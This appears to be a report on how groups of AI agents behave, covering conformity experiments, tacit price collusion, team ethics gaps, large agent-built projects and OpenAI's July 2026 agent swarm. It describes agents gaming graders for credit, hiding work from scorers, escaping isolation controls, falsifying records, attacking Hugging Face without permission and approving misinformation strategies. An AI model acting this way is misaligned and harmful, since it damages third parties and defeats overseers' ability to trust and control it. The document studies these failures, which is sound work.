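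Conformity can also make a group's habits hard to change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes work in which a minority of agents changed the outcome for a whole group. In a later study by De Marzo's team, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into bad collective states purely by conforming, and they did not simply recover when the researchers reversed the conditions that caused the shift. This is unsurprising given the magnet formula, because once most agents have moved to the bad option, each sees a majority for it and stays there even after the original cause has gone.

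### Sellers, queues and committees

The harm from conformity is more obvious when agents have money or resources at stake. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong, most of them familiar from human organisations. In one simulation, agents acting as sellers in a market drifted towards strategies that kept prices high, even though they had no channel for making a deal. In another, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents could favour each other and delay everyone else.

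Economists call the sellers' behaviour tacit collusion, a term that does not imply the agents intended anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, uses words such as "colluding" only to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

In other simulations, agents made decisions as a group. When they debated under a moderator, the majority tended to get its way even if the moderator had started with the opposite view. When one agent was marked as an authority, later agents abandoned plans that met the written standards and adopted its position. Huang and colleagues report that collusion-like behaviour and conformity appeared frequently across repeated trials and many conditions, so they do not regard either as a rare accident.

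To find out what caused the failures, the researchers kept the agents' prompts, roles and objectives the same and changed features such as who could send messages to whom, which agents took part, whether anyone had authority and how much the queue fee cost. The conditions had different effects:

- Warning the agents not to collude, or telling them to be fair, was often not enough while collusion still paid and nothing in the simulation prevented it.
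- Agents did worst when their roles were partly specified. They did better with very clear roles, which they followed, and with very vague ones, which let them adapt.

It would be hard to guess the last result, that a somewhat clearer instruction can make a group perform worse. The price result is less surprising. Economists have known for decades that sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high without any agreement, so they could have predicted it without testing any agents. Because the study started mostly from known human failures, it shows that language models can reproduce them but is less likely to reveal failures that have no human counterpart.

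### How a team loses its objectors

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, explain how teams came to propose plans, such as the predatory-lending campaign, that a single agent avoided. In the simulated consultancy, agents ignored emails about ethics. If one of them refused to contribute, the others also stopped emailing it and carried on among themselves, although nobody had instructed them to exclude objectors. The agent that wrote the final proposal was therefore less likely to refuse.

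In a simulated software company, the agents had to approve one another's work, but this did not help much. One task was recommending news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed.

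Single agents might have scored higher on ethics than teams only because they refused more tasks, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. To check this, Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. With Claude Opus 4.1, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale, so refusals explained only about a fifth of it. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored teams lower, at 0.38 out of 1 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

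The researchers had also told the single agent to imagine a discussion among members of a consultancy before it wrote its proposal, so playing several roles does not explain the gap. The team's agents worked in separate sessions, which seems to matter because a concern one agent raised could fail to reach the others.

The gap was smaller with the newer Opus 4.5, but not on every task. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

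| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Treating suspected sepsis on a budget | 0.154 | 0.007 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 by the same amount alone and in a team, so the gap between the single agent and the team remained. A developer that saw only the single agent's improvement could not have predicted on which tasks that gap would remain.

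OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini teams struggled because their agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Most of these ethics scores measure how well a model follows the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which OpenAI did not train its models on. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies of three to 16 agents, with different hierarchies and lines of communication, and found that these differences had little effect on the gap, while the choice of model mattered much more.

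### Cheating and protest among 100 agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of a larger group, which Clark (2026) describes in detail in *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful solution. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

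After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that made the automatic grader accept worthless proofs. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems, including the open conjectures.

DeepMind sorted the agents by what they did:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
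|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

In De Marzo's experiment, the larger side usually wins. Here the objectors outnumbered the cheats but still lost, because a problem left the pool once it counted as solved. An agent that worked for an hour on a real proof could lose the problem to one that worked for a minute on a false proof. Some agents changed sides after this had happened to them repeatedly. Others that changed sides had seen false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and treated the warning about cheating as a bluff.

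The objectors warned other agents, filed bug reports, proposed fixes to the grader and asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats. One announced a boycott in its research journal and stopped proving theorems. Another wrote on the message board that the conference was "a sham". Several agents that had used the flaw also reported it. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents could not challenge a result or remove it from the library.

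Testing the agents separately would probably have missed the problem. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw during the run. In a test of ten separate agents, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none finds it. In a group of 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and with a shared library, all of them can then use the discovery.

DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents open channels that people can monitor, along with rules for settling disputes and penalties that increase with each offence. The Indian Express quotes their argument that taking away legitimate channels "only encourages" agents to create hidden ones. In this run, the public channels left a clear record of both the cheating and the protest, but they also spread the cheating. The case study didn't include a comparison group with fewer channels, so the evidence for the claim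 about hidden channels comes from incidents elsewhere, such as one involving OpenAI's agents that July. The run does show that a channel is little use for oversight if nobody acts within half an hour on what appears there.

### Fifty agents that got little done

Coordination that nobody asked for can also make a group less capable. Researchers from Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator ran the Minecraft trial that produced the fertiliser appointment, using 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents. Zombies killed many of them on the first night. Agents lost very little by dying, but Tom's Hardware reports that the group then abandoned many of its ambitious projects and grew cautious and bureaucratic. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in groups of coding agents.

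Earlier and much weaker agents appeared to do better. *Project Sid* (2024) reported that large groups of agents in Minecraft developed specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. However, its organisers told BBC Science Focus (*1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*) that they had to add mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing. The two results may therefore differ more because of how much the organisers intervened than because of the agents.

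Anthropic offers an explanation for the bureaucracy. Its researchers find that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. Agents do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy, much like 50 colonists with one vague objective.

In the same trial, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in a team combat game. When a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents found the cause and told one another how to work around it, whereas several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In a different strategy game, the GPT teams won six matches out of seven. The researchers thought that the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions democratically. Seven matches cannot show whether the GPT teams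 won because of their organisation or their individual skill. The civilisation test is evidence that 50 capable agents can achieve little, but it had no single agent or smaller group for comparison, so it does not show whether fewer agents would have achieved more.

### Predicting a group from its members

Most of the behaviour in these studies depends on what other agents have already done, so an ordinary test of a single agent would not reveal it. An agent tested alone cannot follow a majority, keep prices high with a rival or leave a colleague off an email.

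De Marzo's and Flint's experiments nevertheless suggest that a different kind of single-agent test could help. A developer could show one instance thousands of invented lists of other agents' choices and calculate β from how often it joins the majority. The developer could then use the formula to predict whether a group of a given size will agree, without running the group. Flint and colleagues did something very similar when they simulated 10,000 agents from one model's responses.

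Measuring an agent's responses works when the agent can face only a few kinds of situation. An agent in DeepMind's experiment could receive any message that 99 others might write, and nobody can measure its response to all of them. For such work, a developer has to run the group to see what happens, and the result may hold only for that model and those rules. If DeepMind had left solved problems open for further proofs, for example, honest agents would have lost much less by continuing, and some of the five that changed sides might not have.

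## Large projects carried out by groups of agents

Controlled experiments mostly use short, cheap tasks that researchers can repeat many times. Some developers have instead given a group of agents one large project, such as writing a database or settling a famous mathematical problem, and published the result. These projects are the best evidence of how much a group can produce. They are weaker evidence of what the extra agents contributed, because the developer has usually run the project only once.

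### A C compiler by 16 agents

A compiler turns code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents write one from scratch for the C language. It had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had no manager and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes into the common version. A new session then replaced it and chose another task, using notes that earlier sessions had left. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

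The agents wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. It can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most test suites. But it generates less efficient code than GCC, an established free compiler, does with all its optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on PCs. By the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's faults but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and likened it to a "competent textbook implementation", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

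Carlini let the agents work unsupervised and spent most of his effort on the environment they worked in, mainly on tests they could use to check their code. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Running more agents then added almost nothing, which in the economic models corresponds to a λ of about zero.

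Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and having the new compiler compile only a random selection. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. The method worked because a finished C compiler already existed. A group building something new would have nothing to compare it with.

### From a browser to a database

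Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, used a larger group of agents early in 2026 to build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor's Wilson Lin calls it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The company then reorganised its agents and had the old and new versions of the group each write the database program SQLite in the Rust language, working from SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet.

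Both versions had planners, which divided the work, and workers, which carried it out. Cursor mainly changed what happened when their work collided.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Two planners designed the same component in different ways | Planners settle design questions before delegating, and no two parts of the project may decide the same question |
| Planners kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code refers to them |
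| Workers overwrote each other's changes or abandoned their own | A neutral agent merges conflicting changes |
| Popular files became enormous | Workers report such a file, and another agent splits it up |
| Agents avoided changing central code that needed it | Any agent may make a focused change and leave a note explaining it |

Cursor also added reviewers that saw different amounts of information, because no single kind of reviewer caught every error. Another addition was a short guide that the agents wrote for their successors.

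With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old group saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new group. But it also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor stopped it, while the new group ran into fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old group had split the program into 54 components, including three separate packages for the same query language, whereas the new group needed nine components.

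Cursor graded the results on millions of queries from a test suite hidden from the agents. After four hours, the new groups answered between 73 and 85 per cent of them correctly and the old ones between 11 and 77 per cent, depending on the models. Every new group later reached 100 per cent. The cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The cheapest run used an expensive model only for planning, and its workers cost $411, compared with $9,373 for the workers in the most expensive run.

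Because the models and the time limit were the same, the improvement came from the organisation and the software that supported it. Tests of the old group would have badly underestimated what the same models could do. Lin's results do not show how many agents the task needed, because he compared two ways of organising a large group and did not compare a large group with a small one.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

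Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 agents in four groups of 16 did the first translation in about two days, and each change went through two reviews designed to find faults. None of the new code compiled at first, and agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

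The project took 11 days and used about 50 workflows, which are scripted procedures for giving agents tasks and checking the results. Sumner, the only engineer, had not expected the attempt to work. Willison (2026) quotes him recalling that he spent most of that time reading the agents' output and having Claude change the procedure whenever he found a problem.

Bun already had a test suite with a million individual checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run the same checks on the translation as on the original. He says that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and that it started 10 per cent faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a version of Bun newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim. Regular use by people outside the project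 is a harder test than a demonstration, although translating a program requires far fewer decisions than writing a new one.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier-Stokes problem

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The problem is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the answer is yes, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is one of the versions of the problem the institute accepts.

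OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, the company assigned agents running an unreleased model to all those still open. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

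Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers concluded that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems, gave them the new result and, during the run, replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. One group of about 10,000 agents that received these ideas found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version that a computer could check.

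The Navier-Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If 10,000 agents had sent all the messages, they would have averaged 270 each, or about three an hour. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By Willison's rough calculation, the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier-Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which is consistent with Bubeck's figure.

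The agents also built on the work of two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made it work for fluids without viscosity, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to obtain a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

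### What outsiders had verified by December 2026

OpenAI published a written proof of about 165 pages and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check makes a logical error very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

The Lean version does not show that the written proof is correct, because the two differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares them and reports that one estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in Lean needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

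They use a much simpler example to show how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it wrote a correct proof instead. A reader who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

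Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but take no position on whether the paper is correct. They want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other proof. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The article calls the mismatch "unlikely to be fatal". The Clay institute would not recognise a solution until at least two years after publication, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

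On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also claimed to have solved the problem, with a stronger result than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. They had worked on related problems with the help of AI models for most of a year, and rumours about their work had prompted OpenAI's effort.

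None of these checks covers how OpenAI's agents reached the proof. The number of agents, the 88 hours and the extent of human help come from OpenAI's account. The company says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models, but it denies that its researchers or agents saw their work.

Outsiders have checked another OpenAI result in a similarly limited way. In November, five physicists chosen by the company confirmed that a Lean proof about Yang-Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles, addressed the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

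### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. A few results did not follow the standard procedure, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two of them, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

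Outsiders had verified much less of this collection than of the Navier-Stokes theorem. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version in October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release but did not endorse the results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also kept its prompts private. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the runs to confirm that one agent was enough.

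### How much the number of agents contributed

Noam Brown of OpenAI gives the model most of the credit for the Navier-Stokes proof. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as quoted by Understanding AI. He added that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, though OpenAI had not tried that.

A percentage split of credit between the new model and the size of the group is hard to interpret. If 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed, and so would one copy of the new model in the time available, the proof needed both the new model and the large group. It is more useful to ask how long a smaller group would have taken.

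If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, and Ord's estimate of λ, between 0.5 and 0.7, held for such a large group, a thousand agents would have taken three to five times as long, or 12 to 18 days. A single agent would have taken between one and six years, if it could have solved the problem at all. These times are probably too long, because OpenAI started with far fewer agents and λ may be lower in very large groups. Even so, they show how Brown could be right about the model while the group still made a large practical difference, because few developers would wait six years for one agent to finish, especially when a better model might replace it within months.

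The October manuscripts support Brown's view that the model is very strong, since single agents apparently solved hundreds of open problems, but they do not show whether a single agent could have solved Navier-Stokes. Carlini's project also suggests that the model matters. When he gave the same task to earlier versions of Claude, Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Cursor's experiment produced big improvements with the same models, so organisation matters too. None of these projects varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same.

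### Successes chosen by the developer

Developers choose which runs to publish, and they rarely announce failed ones. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. If it had tried 1,000 problems and solved only these ten, the total cost per solution would be up to $200,000.

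In October OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each of the 372 families of results. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each family took about 32 hours of computation instead of the published average of three. Some failures may have been much shorter, and one problem may have led to several results, but the published average still leaves out most of the attempts.

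The Navier-Stokes effort covered six Millennium problems, and Brown said "we didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The other five did not get a fair test, because OpenAI moved agents away from them once Navier-Stokes looked promising. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, so the cost of the Navier-Stokes work alone understates what OpenAI spent to get one solution.

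Developers sometimes describe their own work inaccurately. OpenAI said in August that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts found ideas from recent papers, without proper citation, in two of the most exciting solutions. The experts could find these because OpenAI had published the proofs. A claim that people gave the agents little help is much harder to check without the prompts and a record of the run. The mathematicians advising OpenAI had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October OpenAI gave estimates of the computation.

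### Why programs and proofs dominate

Nearly all the successful projects produced something that a computer could check. A group that works for days without supervision needs to know whether it is making progress, and Carlini warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the check is nearly perfect. Tests also help divide the work, since each agent can fix a different failure. They let people trust a result that is too long to read, such as Bun's million lines of new code.

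Checks matter more as a project gets longer. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error that would ruin the result. Without checks, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. If a test catches 99 per cent of the errors in time to fix them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, even though the agents are no more skilful. If the agents were writing a legal strategy or a history of a war, no program could find most of their mistakes. People would have to read the text to find them, and a larger group of agents would produce more of it.

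Even in software, quality was less reliable where the tests did not measure it. In one of Cursor's comparisons, both the old and new groups eventually passed every query in the hidden suite, but the old group used 64,305 lines for the main part of the program and the new one used 9,908. The longer program would be much harder to maintain. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all its tests but still produced slow code. Mathematicians similarly complain that many of the AI companies' proofs are almost impossible for people to understand.

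The SQLite project is a partial exception because the agents never saw the tests that Cursor used to grade them. But they could run their own code and compare its behaviour with the 835-page manual. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had very probably seen it in training, though they could not look it up during the project. Few tasks outside software come with such a detailed specification of the finished product.

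## The unplanned coordination of OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI had given the agents that worked on Navier-Stokes a way to message one another. Less than two months earlier, a large group of the company's agents had formed by accident. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that each was supposed to take alone. About 1,200 of them found one another, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

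Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed these events from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and tried to mislead the program that scored the test. The investigators' statements about what the agents wanted or believed rest on the reasoning text that the agents wrote as they worked.

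### From a note in May to the August reports

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in a shared system, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes as a message board |
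| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared system. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | An agent that is stuck on its task starts a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
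| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face and then the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI (2026) updated its first public notice on 29 July to say that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how its models had behaved.

Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the board before the attack. But the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed a security flaw and restarted the test.

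### Coordinators, teams and rules

Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Over the whole period, agents sent an average of about 58 messages and files each, roughly a fifth of the average in the Navier-Stokes run, where messaging was part of the design.

Most of the agents that used the board were stuck. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

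The agent that started the board was seeking help with a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and far more computation left, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent, called PHASEONE[big] in the report, became the group's main coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

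Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 per cent, but even 15 per cent would be around 180 agents. But the group had no single leader. Other agents sent nine-tenths of the assignments, and different coordinators took over when the attack on Hugging Face began.

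Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams to solve it or to cheat on it. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together on larger projects.

When several agents depended on the same resource, they named an owner for it and posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to control its use. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file, because the team had agreed that only the owner would write to it. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected, and the owner later thanked it.

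The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another complained that someone had changed its work even though it had posted a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a message accusing an agent of blocking a shared queue and ignoring requests to pause.

New customs spread when agents copied one another. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main board had become too crowded. Later that day, others were copying the arrangement. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. Nineteen of them signed 429 messages that day, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

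### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computation left, or that expected to fail anyway because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. One agent agreed to try a risky experiment and report the result, but never posted again. The others concluded that its run had ended and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

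Recruiters also pressured other agents. One agent promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another replied that its score was already lost and that the information would save "hundreds". The first agent reasoned that fairness favoured going ahead, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm whether it then did so.

It is unclear how much these agents gave up. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Patel asks Cotra about the objection that agents certain to fail had nothing to lose. One agent that ended its run early had a lot of computation left, but it put the value of continuing at "maybe already near zero". If it believed that, it gave up almost nothing by helping the others. The agent that had first proposed this kind of experiment abandoned its own experiment shortly before finishing, because it judged that the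 risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

There is better evidence that agents spent effort helping one another. They regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents leaving the common work to others so they could concentrate on their own, a familiar problem in human groups.

### Results beyond a single agent

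Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is partly because an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn from how the answer is scored. Some agents in the group arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished, and others used it to plan further attempts. The first of these experiments revealed very little, but a later one, which about a dozen agents helped prepare, revealed part of how the scoring worked.

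A lone agent could not have done this in any amount of time, so it meets the stricter half of the definition of a group capability. But it may not require hundreds of agents, because several working one after another could in principle do the same if each could leave notes for the next. Having hundreds at once made it easier to find volunteers and to work on several approaches at the same time.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their judgement because they could not compare the group with a lone agent, so they do not know how difficult the milestones were. The group also never reached its main goal in the period they studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted agents from it.

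On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said that OpenAI's technical report seems to describe agents running a different model, which found the group's old messages on 19 July and completed one of its unfinished projects. If so, the group's discoveries outlasted the agents that made them, and testing either model separately would not have revealed what the second could do with the first one's notes.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

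Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects outsiders' initial belief, shared by Platformer's own earlier coverage, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Within four hours of the board's creation, agents had confirmed a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first night. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to get past the check they expected.

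Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Many agents had more than one:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or equipment that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
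| Resetting the program that the test had told them to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but most agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

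Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent confirmed a breakthrough, the share rose to more than 90 per cent, although some took part only briefly. Cotra says that most of the attackers were newcomers who found the attack already under way. The breakthrough gave agents a reason to join other than conformity. Conformity alone would not explain how the shift began, because in De Marzo's formula an option that a fifth of the agents support does not grow into a majority. Once most agents had joined, newcomers also had a majority to follow.

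Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. According to OpenAI, one paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

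Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was happening, and none of those agents did. In DeepMind's experiment, agents did send complaints to the organisers. They had an official way to do so, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrote that there was nobody to tell.

### What Cotra had wrong

After the report appeared, Cotra listed five mistaken beliefs she had held at the start of the investigation. She had thought that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had suspected that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled or described something minor, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test. She was also surprised that agents would risk their own tasks for the group, and that they went to such lengths to falsify records of their actions.

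Other people had also pictured a single attacker. Fortune (2026) printed a question about the attack on 24 July that referred to the attacker as "it": "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

Some of Cotra's surprises are about the agents' abilities, and others are about their inclinations. One surprise about ability was that more than a thousand agents could build a working organisation in a few days without a manager or any software designed for it, which nobody had shown before. It was no surprise that single agents could break into computer systems, since ExploitGym exists to measure that skill. The agents' goal and their readiness to help one another were surprises about inclination. The message boards and falsified records involved both, because the agents had to be able to create them and had to do so without being asked.

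Tests of ability can miss a rare inclination, and a group may need only one member to act on it. In DeepMind's experiment, it was enough for one agent to discover the grader's flaw. In July, well over a thousand agents used the main board without having started it.

### Disagreement about how serious it was

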